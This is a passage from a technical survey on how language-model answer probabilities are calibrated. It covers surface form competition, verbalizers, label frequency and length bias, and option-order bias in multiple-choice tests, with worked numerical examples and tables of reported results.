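| FLAN-T5 XXL (instruction-tuned) | 3.4 | 34.2 | 99.4 | 54.3 | 98.3 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 4.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 | 65.3 | 100.0 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the bound held for fewer than 4% of questions for each of these models. Letters nearly removed the possibility of competition, but accuracy rose sharply only for the instruction-tuned models, and OPT 30B's accuracy fell.

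OPT may be bad at connecting letters with the answers they stand for. A third prompt format helps to test this by listing the options without letters and still having the model score the words. On CommonsenseQA, this raised OPT's answer mass from 1.6% to 75.8% but lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 35.4%, so the letters cannot be the whole explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the question-only prompt suits pretrained models because it is closest to the text prediction they were trained on.

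The effect of domain PMI also depends on the prompt format. On MMLU, it raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003 from 47.5% to 51.9% when the prompt didn't list the options, but lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 52.9% when the prompt listed them with letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend domain PMI without listed options for pretrained models, and lettered options without domain PMI for instruction-tuned ones. Most models in use today are instruction-tuned, so domain PMI matters less than it did in 2021.

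### The bound protects the choice but not the confidence

Suppose two options have raw probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, and 0.30 lies outside. The gap of 0.50 is larger than 0.30, so competition cannot change the answer. The renormalized confidence is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. What the confidence should be depends on where the 0.30 belongs. If the grouped probabilities are calibrated, so that a test made up of such questions has an accuracy equal to the grouped probability of the top option, the errors are:

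| The outside 0.30 consists of | Grouped probability and accuracy | ECE of raw confidence | ECE of renormalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other wordings of the top option | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Other wordings of the second option | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The chosen answers are the same in every cell, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. Renormalizing works well if the probability on unlisted wordings is split between the options in roughly the same proportions as the probability on listed ones. It works badly if the runner-up has many more unlisted wordings than the winner.

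With only two options, $r = 1 - a - b$, so the condition $r < a - b$ holds exactly when $a > 0.5$. This is true, for example, when the top option has probability 0.51 and the second has almost none. The renormalized confidence is then almost 1.00, but if the outside probability all belongs to the second option, the grouped confidence is 0.51. Protecting the confidence as well requires $r$ itself to be small, since the grouped probability of the top option always lies between $a$ and $a + r$.

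### Which strings are the same answer

The formula takes the groups $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ as given, but forming them requires judgement, because a group depends on the other options as well as on the meaning of the words. In the standard example, Wiegreffe and colleagues put "bath" and "bathtub" in the group of "whirlpool bath". This is reasonable when the alternative is "puddle", but if "bathtub" were also an option, "bath" could belong with either "bathtub" or "whirlpool bath".

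"It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are a harder case. Both explain why a bar closed, and Holtzman and colleagues treat them as two correct answers that should both score well. But they are different times. Adding their probabilities is reasonable for the question "Why did the bar close?", but for "When did the bar close?" it would count a wrong answer as right. Whether the difference in meaning matters therefore depends on the question.

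A similar problem arises when one answer is more specific than another. Suppose a model that is asked where someone was born gives "Seattle" 0.5, "Washington State" 0.3 and "Portland" 0.2. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) groups two answers only if each implies the other. "Seattle" implies "Washington State" but not the reverse, so the confidence in "Seattle" is 0.5. A rule that required implication in only one direction would make it 0.8. Since the rule also determines whether an answer matches the reference answer, it can change both the confidence and the accuracy that go into the ECE.

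*Calibration Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of confidence under changes of wording, uses a language model to group answers according to written rules. Under these rules, "Mount Everest" matches "Everest" and "Paris" matches "The capital of France", but "Pacific Ocean" does not match "Atlantic Ocean". The rules also require the model to ignore expressions of doubt, so it groups "Jupiter" with "I think it's Jupiter". This makes sense for counting answers, but it removes any doubt expressed in them.

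Adding up the probabilities of different wordings counts some probability twice when one wording is the beginning of another. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Shylock" with a probability of 0.60, and with "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" with a probability of 0.18. The sum is 0.78, but the 0.60 already includes the 0.18. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the total probability of the answer options cannot exceed one if no option is the beginning of another. Two such options may start with the same tokens, but they then continue differently, so their combined probability is at most that of the shared beginning. At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions they used break this condition. Synonyms break it much more often, because one wording is often a longer version of another. Scoring each string together with a marker that ends the answer fixes the error.

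Multiplying token probabilities also puts longer wordings at a disadvantage. Lamb and colleagues compensate by taking the $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens, so a four-token answer with a probability of 0.0256 scores 0.4. The scores no longer add up to one, so the researchers divide each score by the total over all groups.

### Grouping answers before computing confidence

If the possible answers are known, one can list the wordings for each answer in advance and add up their probabilities. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both count as "urgent". Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 with one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 with a reworded prompt containing the same information. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both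 times.

Dixon also proves that a low answer mass magnifies grouping mistakes. If the errors in the groups' probabilities add up to at most $e$ and the answer mass is at least $m_0$, then the errors after renormalizing add up to at most $2e/m_0$. A total error of 0.03 can become 0.075 when the answer mass is 0.80, and 0.30 when it is 0.20.

On 200 short market commentaries that a reader had sorted into four categories, probabilities summed over phrases were more accurate than those the same model printed when asked (88.5% against 81.5%), and their Brier score was 0.144 lower. But the summed probabilities were still not calibrated. In a simulation where the right probabilities were known, the spread of the uncorrected probabilities had about zero correlation with the spread of the right ones. The correlation rose to 0.74 after Dixon fitted a correction on separate cases.

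*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal state, here which secret word that model is hiding. Scoring a fixed list of 20 candidate words instead of letting the oracle write freely raised accuracy for every oracle, more than doubled it for the two weakest, and gave well-calibrated confidence without rescaling. The paper attributes the improvement to removing surface form competition. However, almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 candidates, so much of the gain probably came from excluding unrelated words and only some from merging synonyms.

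For open questions, researchers usually sample many replies, group equivalent ones and take each group's share of the replies as its confidence. This requires no list of synonyms, because every reply falls into some group. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) describes the target as the probability of an answer or any equivalent one, and treats short answers as equivalent if they match after punctuation and capitalization are standardized.

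Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this on the largest scale, with more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 replies per question on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, then used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". They measured confidence as the share of replies in the largest group. Pretrained models were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments where they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

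They attribute this to the training objective. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its largest group has 70% of the probability. Lowering the probability of every string in that group would make the model better at predicting text, so pretraining should remove the error. This explanation holds only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer, and only for training that rewards accurate prediction.

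The exceptions fit this account. Models trained further on human preferences were often overconfident. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step on school mathematics were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but its share of the answers was well below 100%.

The sampling temperature also matters. It divides all logits, so values below 1 favour the most probable tokens. Lamb and colleagues found that fixed temperatures such as the usual 0.5 gave poorly calibrated groups, and that fitting a single temperature on separate questions improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers.

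Sampling at a low temperature can bring surface form competition back. Suppose one answer has six single-token wordings with probability 0.10 each, and another answer has one wording with probability 0.40. At a temperature of 1, the first answer gets 60% of the samples. A temperature of 0.5 squares and renormalizes the probabilities, so the first answer's share falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.16) = 27%.

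Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared grouping with two other methods on 1,500 hard factual questions, using a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They measured root mean square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so it is never smaller than the ECE with the same bins. Grouping 16 samples gave an error of 0.251, compared with 0.778 for the probability the model stated in words and 0.700 for its renormalized probability of "True" when asked to check its answer.

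Grouping also ranked right answers above wrong ones far better, with an AUC of 0.825 against 0.559 and 0.596. But an error of 0.251 is still large. Sixteen samples also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true share is 50%. In a separate test on six models, going from 4 to 16 samples lowered the average error from 0.436 to 0.339.

Unlike the other two methods, grouping gives two wordings of an answer the same confidence by construction. Rewording the question can still change that confidence. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased factual prompts, the grouped confidence changed by 0.163 on average.

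## Label words and how their frequency and length shift probabilities

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings requires a list of words for each answer. In classification, the researcher writes this list, called the verbalizer, and can turn the probabilities of its words into a confidence score in several ways.

With one word per class, the probability of a class is the renormalized probability of its word. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, extend this to several words per class. They call the extension a multi-verbalizer, and it averages the words' logits:

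$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|V_y|}\sum_{t \in V_y} z_t\Big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|V_{y'}|}\sum_{t \in V_{y'}} z_t\Big)}$$

Here $V_y$ is the set of words for class $y$ and $z_t$ is the logit of word $t$. Averaging logits ranks classes by the geometric mean of their words' probabilities, so it can pick a different class than summing the probabilities does. Suppose a model gives "science" 0.10, "physics" 0.02, "sports" 0.06 and "football" 0.05. Summing picks the science class, 0.12 to 0.11, but averaging logits picks the sports class, whose geometric mean is about 0.055 compared with 0.045 for science.

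| Rule | Science | Sports | Renormalized probability of Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Sum of both words | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Average of the logits | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.45 |

Only the sum of a class's word probabilities is itself a probability, that of the next token being one of those words, but it favours classes with long word lists. Averaging removes that advantage but makes the result sensitive to rare words. If the list for Science held "science" at 0.10 and an obscure term at 0.00001, the sum would stay at about 0.10, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.001.

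Schick and colleagues looked for a way to choose label words automatically from 50 labeled examples. They further trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. On a test with ten question topics, accuracy was 47.0% with random words, 62.9% with automatically chosen words and 66.2% with words chosen by hand. Their first selection rule picked "the", "reader" and "Your" for almost every topic because it gave high scores to words that were probable on a topic's texts and hardly lowered those scores when the words were also probable on all the other topics' texts.

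### Knowledgeable prompt-tuning

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, took the idea of many words per class furthest. They drew related words from an online word network and from sentiment dictionaries, so that "physics" could count towards Science, and then refined the lists in four steps:

1. They estimated each word's prior, its average probability over 200 unlabeled texts, and removed words whose prior was very low.
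2. They removed words whose probabilities across those texts did not follow the name of their own class more closely than the names of the other classes. "Physiology", for example, can be probable in texts about sport as well as science.
3. They divided each remaining word's probability by its prior.
4. Where labeled examples were available, they learned a weight for each word.

Without labeled examples they skipped the fourth step and averaged the corrected probabilities. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa in that setting, in percent:

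| Verbalizer | AG News | DBpedia | Yahoo | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 75.1 | 66.6 | 45.4 | 80.2 | 86.4 |
| Class name, divided by its prior | 79.9 | 73.9 | 58.0 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Many words, unrefined | 55.5 | 64.5 | 42.4 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Many words, refined | 84.8 | 82.2 | 61.6 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

On the three topic tests (the first three columns), a long unrefined list was worse than the class name alone. The third step produced most of the improvement. On AG News it raised the score from 55.5% to 81.4%, and the first two steps added only 3.4 points more. A long list contains words of very different frequency, and their prior probabilities outweigh the evidence in the text unless the researcher divides them out.

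### Common label words win too often

Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with single words and named it common token bias, a preference for answers that are frequent in a model's training text. In the DBpedia task, the model must identify the type of thing an article describes, choosing from 14 classes that are equally common in the test. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a word's frequency in Google's Ngrams counts and the rate at which GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67. Word frequency therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation, which leaves room for other causes, and 14 labels are a small sample. On a test of factual recall, the model often answered with common names such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one.

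These results are counts of predictions, but they also imply an effect on confidence. Suppose an article fits two classes equally well, but one label word is four times as probable as the other in that position regardless of the article. The model then gives the classes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. If both classes are equally common in the test set, such answers have 80% confidence but are right half the time.

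Rare words can also make poor labels. When Schick and colleagues allowed any word in the vocabulary, their improved rule chose "phylogen" and "PLoS" for Science and "gcc" for Computer. They therefore restricted the choice to words that were already probable in the label's position, reasoning that models understand frequent words better.

### Long labels lose, and then win too often

Many labels are longer than one token. Some studies score only the first token, which gives "very positive" and "very negative" the same score. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens distinguishes them but favours short labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call this label length bias. On a set of questions from Yahoo, Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports".

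The usual remedy is to take the $n$-th root for a label of $n$ tokens, as Lamb and colleagues do for sampled answers. But the later tokens of a label are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. After "Business &", the token "Finance" is nearly certain, and this raises the average for the whole label whatever the text says. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also divide by the same quantity for a content-free input $x_{\text{cf}}$, such as "N/A". They call this normalized contextual calibration:

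$$s(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid x_{\text{cf}})^{1/n}}$$

In practice, they average the denominator over five content-free inputs.

Suppose a model labels news stories as "Sports", which is one token, or "Business & Finance", which is three. Whatever the text, the model gives "&" a probability of 0.8 after "Business", and "Finance" a probability of 0.9 after "Business &". One story is about a football club's accounts, and the other is a match report.

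| Story and label | Raw probability | After the $n$-th root | Same for "N/A" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts: Sports | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.67 |
| Accounts: Business & Finance | 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.448 | 0.416 | 1.08 |
| Match: Sports | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 2.00 |
| Match: Business & Finance | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036 | 0.330 | 0.416 | 0.79 |

The raw probabilities classify the accounts story as Sports. Taking the root corrects that error but puts the match report under Business & Finance. The final scores classify both correctly, with renormalized confidences of 0.62 and 0.72.

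Dividing the raw probabilities without taking the root would also work in this example, but it fails for labels that are very long or rare. If a label of 20 tokens has a probability of $10^{-14}$ after the text and $10^{-16}$ after "N/A", its ratio is 100, which is higher than the ratio of almost any short label. Taking the 20th root reduces it to 1.26. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed this by adding the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth label in a sentiment task. For a text from a customer delighted with a product, plain division gave the Dickens passage 0.99, while their method gave it 0.04 and "very positive" 0.81.

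Normalizing for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the label, also shrinks the evidence for long labels. A text that makes a label eight times as probable multiplies the score by 8 if the label has one token but only by 2 if it has three.

With five demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1 over eight tests was 54.2 with raw probabilities, 54.7 with the root alone, 15.4 with plain division and 63.5 with the full method. F1 combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its members that the model finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes. The gain was largest on tests with long labels. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of customer request and labels averaging 3.5 tokens, the score rose from 37.8 to 59.5. On AG News it fell from 83.8 to 78.0, probably because the demonstrations already showed the model all four labels.

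The effect on calibration was much smaller. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correctly present their method as the most reliable of the four they plotted, but the improvement over the root alone was slight. Over the same eight tests, the full method lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.135 to 0.133, while it raised F1 by almost nine points.

### Few studies measure calibration by verbalizer

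Most experiments on label words report only accuracy or F1. Few, if any, report the ECE of several verbalizers on the same task, which is needed to measure how much the choice of words changes calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee similarly complain that researchers rarely report both calibration and robustness to prompt changes for the same models on the same examples.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, trained Mistral-7B to classify patents with three ways of writing the answer, but did not measure calibration for any of them. On a task with five classes, F1 was 0.753 with letters as identifiers, 0.785 with full names and 0.850 with a list in JSON, a structured data format. On a task where a patent can have several labels, the same formats scored 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838, largely because the scoring program could not read many of the answers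 in the first two. The paper reports ECE only for a different classifier, a small trained layer that reads the model's internal state and needs no label words. It concludes that the version with written answers would need a separate calibration step, which may be right.

### Urns and marbles as a test with known probabilities

In ordinary tests, it is hard to tell a biased probability from a justified one because nobody knows how probable "Sports" should be for a given article. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, avoided this by writing questions whose details determine the right probability. In one, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply its colour. The probability of "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

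Accuracy would not reveal this error, because red is the better guess and no model can be right more often than one that always names the more numerous colour. The model's confidence is wrong, since answers given with 99.7% confidence would be right half the time.

Lovering and colleagues used 165,000 problems about colours, 33,600 short stories of other kinds and 4,500 problems that ask for a random whole number from a range. They added up the probabilities of a word's variants with and without a capital or leading space, and prompted the instruction-tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers. They measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. For two options whose probabilities add up to one, this distance is about 1.4 times the error in either probability.

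| Rule or model | Distance on colour problems |
|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.40 |
| Always 100% on the more numerous colour | 0.47 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 |

GPT-4o's value of 0.40 corresponds to an average error of about 28 percentage points. None of the 12 instruction-tuned models did as well as the fixed 70% rule, and on the short stories none even beat the 100% rule.

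**Word identity and order.** Two problems differ only in the order of the colours. In both, the first colour has 51 items and the second has 98, so the first should get a probability of 0.34. A model that ignores the colours would give the first option the same probability both times.

| Model | First option is purple | First option is white |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.687 | 0.027 |
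| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.000 | 0.101 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.999 | 0.951 |

Llama and Mixtral favour purple regardless of the numbers. Yi favours the first option, but we can't tell from this pair alone whether that is because of its position or its smaller number. To separate such explanations, Lovering and colleagues ran each pair of colours with 100 pairs of numbers, where the first number was the larger in half the cases. When purple came first and white second, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its probability to purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour. Word and position therefore interact, and correcting for each separately would miss part of the effect.

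Lovering and colleagues also estimated how often each number occurs in training text, using a public collection of 3 trillion tokens. On colour problems, every pretrained model's error tended to be larger when the two numbers differed more in frequency (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.71). For the four OpenAI models, the correlation was negative, from −0.40 to −0.61, but this may have little to do with frequency. Numbers that differ more in frequency may also differ more in size, and a model that always chooses the more numerous colour makes a smaller error with 10 marbles against 99 than with 98 against 99.

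**Pretrained and instruction-tuned models.** On the colour problems, the pretrained models gave the two colours only 30% to 54% of their probability, and instruction tuning raised this share to between 54% and 100%. Instruction tuning also reduced the distance for most models, but the distance uses raw probabilities, so any probability given to something other than the two colours counts as error. A model that gave two equally likely colours 0.19 each would have the right ratio between them but still have a distance of 0.44.

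The random-number problems allow a fairer comparison, because the pretrained models already gave the permitted numbers at least 82% of their probability. Instruction tuning made all eight open models worse on these problems. Gemma-2-27B gave the permitted numbers 96% of its probability before tuning and 100% after, but its distance rose from 0.13 to 0.59. On average, the pretrained models gave the most probable number 28% and the instruction-tuned models gave it 66%, when the correct value was 23%. Instruction tuning thus taught the models which answers were permitted but also made them far too certain of one.

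Newer models have the same fault in a more extreme form. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer "1" with a stated probability, making 100 separate requests at each setting. When the stated probability was 49%, the models almost always answered "0". At 50%, the choice depended on the words and their order. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred "sun" to "moon" and "human" to "alien". The study tracked one word in each of 11 pairs, and the model chose that word 75.5% of the time when it came first and 62.6% when it came second.

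At 49%, Gemini chose none of those words, even when they came first. In the colour problems, by contrast, a preferred word could outweigh a large difference in numbers. The tasks also differ, because Yang and Zhang stated the probability directly and counted replies instead of reading token probabilities.

In a practical version, five models had to assign a stretch of genetic sequence to one of two genes. They correctly calculated that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but almost never chose it.

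Training can reduce the problem. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on requests with a known target distribution. The improvement carried over to open-ended requests for something random, but only partly to spreading the correct answers of multiple-choice questions evenly over the answer positions.

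## Option order and option letters in multiple-choice questions

Lettered options avoid several problems with label words, but a model can still favour an option because of its position in the list (option-position bias) or the symbol attached to it, such as "A" (option-letter bias).

In an ordinary list the two go together, since A always comes first and D last. Suppose that position and letter each add a fixed amount to an option's logit:

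$$z(c, i) = s(c) + \underbrace{p(i) + l(i)}_{b(i)}$$

An option's logit can be modeled as $s(c) + b(i)$, where $s(c)$ is the model's score for the content $c$ and $b(i) = p(i) + l(i)$ is the sum of the effects of position $i$ and the $i$-th letter. Moving the right answer from A to D changes its logit by $b(4) - b(1)$. This test measures only the sum of the two effects, so a bonus of 2 for the first position gives the same result as a bonus of 2 for the letter "A". *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test, in which some models avoided D, and acknowledges that the test cannot separate the two biases.

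### Designs that separate letters from positions

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated them by comparing the original list with three rearrangements. For a question about metals, the lists would look like this:

| Version | List | What changes for "copper" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A. copper, B. tin, C. lead, D. zinc | |
| Letters reversed | D. copper, C. tin, B. lead, A. zinc | Letter |
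| Lines reversed | D. zinc, C. lead, B. tin, A. copper | Position |
| Contents reversed | A. zinc, B. lead, C. tin, D. copper | Letter and position |

The researchers counted how often a model chose different content when the option letters, the option positions or both changed. The commercial models PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to position than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, Gemini Pro changed 19.0% of its answers when only the letters moved, 32.1% when only the positions moved and 36.3% when both did. Meta's Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern, and their two biases sometimes offset each other. On HellaSwag, Llama-2-70B changed 52.9% of its answers with the letters reversed and 50.8% with the lines reversed, but only 27.8% when both letter and position changed.

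Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used different tests and reached the opposite conclusion, that letter bias is the main cause and position bias is weaker and irregular. They grouped questions by the letter of the right answer, computed the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0.

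The difference between the two measures may explain part of the disagreement. The standard deviation detects a consistent lean toward certain letters, while Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whatever its direction. A position effect that favours the first option on one question and the last on another would change many answers without producing a lean. Zheng and colleagues' designs also change more than the bias. Shuffled letters look odd, and with them GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. For open models, removing the letters meant scoring the text of each option, which has the same wording problems as cloze prompts.

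More recent evidence also shows that position matters without the usual letters. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the four answer options for questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, but not the questions themselves. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. An aversion to the token "A" would not explain the low rates with Cyrillic letters and digits. The symbols had some effect on the last option, which Sonnet chose 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. Hiding the questions probably exaggerates these preferences, because the model has less evidence to weigh against them.

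Ovcharov also placed the right answer in each position in turn, which tests whether a model uses the options' contents at all. If it ignored them, its accuracy at each position would equal the rate at which it chose that position, and the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet had a strong position bias, with accuracy ranging from 12.2% when the right answer came first to 65.0% when it came last. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it also used the contents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 chose the positions almost evenly, and its accuracies added up to 201%.

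In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. Letters can therefore also weaken a position bias.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave early evidence of how much option order matters. They asked GPT-4 where one would not want a fox, and it chose "hen house" when that was option A. When they moved "hen house" to E, GPT-4 chose "outside bedroom window", which had stayed at D.

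They then used the known answers to find the option orders that helped and hurt each model most. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with the original order, 94.6% with the best orders and 71.7% with the worst. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on abstract algebra ranged from 0% to 85%. These are extreme cases because the best order can differ from question to question, so even a model that always chose A would range from 0% to 100%.

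Zheng and colleagues used a milder test, moving every correct answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all at D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C. Models favour different positions. According to *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last.

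Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on newer models, up to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion parameters. The table gives the difference on MMLU between a model's accuracy at its best letter and at its worst, in percentage points:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
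|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less affected. The smallest model is clearly the most affected, but the link with size is weak among the others. With direct answers, DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5.2's average gap over the four settings (4.4 points) was higher than Qwen3-32B's (3.8).

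Reasoning had a more consistent effect. Asking models to think step by step reduced the gap for six of the eight models, left it unchanged for GPT-5.2 and raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode, in which the model writes long reasoning before it answers, reduced the gap. Reasoning first may help because the model can decide on the content of its answer before it has to choose a letter.

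A model can also have a small bias in English and a large one in another language. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested.

The five examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that the right answers in an example set may be spread unevenly across the letters, so the prompt introduces a bias. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in LLaMA-30B, which avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. The order of the examples also matters, as the next section explains.

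Rating scales have the same problem. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models to rate the sentiment of 200 film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then reversed the scale. Depending on the model, between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% of the ratings changed in meaning. The reversed scale violates the usual convention that a higher number is better, which may explain some of the changes.

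A changed answer can also be random. When Wang and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than running the same prompt twice for only six of the ten models. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, made the same comparison for three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions:

| Model | Answers that differ between two runs of the same order | Answers that differ between two orders |
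|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only Luna's difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the repeated run, Terra's 6.7% would have looked like order sensitivity.

Most studies of older and open models measure the probability of the first token rather than the answer the model writes out. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions whether their results apply to the written answers of instruction-tuned models, which may be less sensitive to option order.

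### How often answers change, and which letters they land on

Ok and colleagues show that a common measure of bias combines two kinds of behaviour. They ask each four-option question four times and rotate the options by one place each time, so that every content has every letter once. A question "flips" if the model's chosen content changes between rotations. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and the positional skew is the standard deviation, across letters, of the shares of answers that flipping questions give to each letter. Then

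$$\text{standard deviation of all letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The identity is exact because a model that chooses the same answer text in all four rotations of a question chooses each letter once. Only questions where the chosen text changes can make the letter totals uneven.

For example, one model flips on 50% of questions, and on these it answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time, for a skew of 0.087. Another flips on only 10% but always answers A on them, for a skew of 0.433. Both have a standard deviation of 0.043 and give A 32.5% of all their answers, although the first is five times as likely to change its answer when the options move.

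Across 41 open models and 12 tests, flip rates were much lower where accuracy was higher (rank correlation −0.95). Within a model, flips concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, and the gap between those probabilities separated flipping from stable questions with a median AUC of 0.85. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had conjectured in 2024 that when a model is unsure between a few options, their placement determines which one it picks. Skew instead followed the model's general preference for certain letters.

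### Averaging over option orders

Since both biases belong to the slot and not to the content, a researcher can cancel them without separating them. The method is to let every content occupy every slot once. If a question has $n$ options, its $n$ cyclic shifts (the rotations described above) do this. In shift $k$, the log-probability of content $c$ is

$$\log P_k(c) = s(c) + b(i_k(c)) - \log Z_k$$

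where $i_k(c)$ is the slot of $c$ in that shift and $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging over all shifts gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \log P_k(c) = s(c) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} b(i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \log Z_k$$

The last two terms are the same for every content, so the differences between the averages depend only on $s$. Applying softmax to the averages gives the probabilities the model would have without the bias. Four shifts are enough for four options, although there are 24 possible orders.

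With two options, the shifts are simply the two possible orders:

| | Copper | Tin |
|---|---|---|
| Copper is A, tin is B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tin is A, copper is B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
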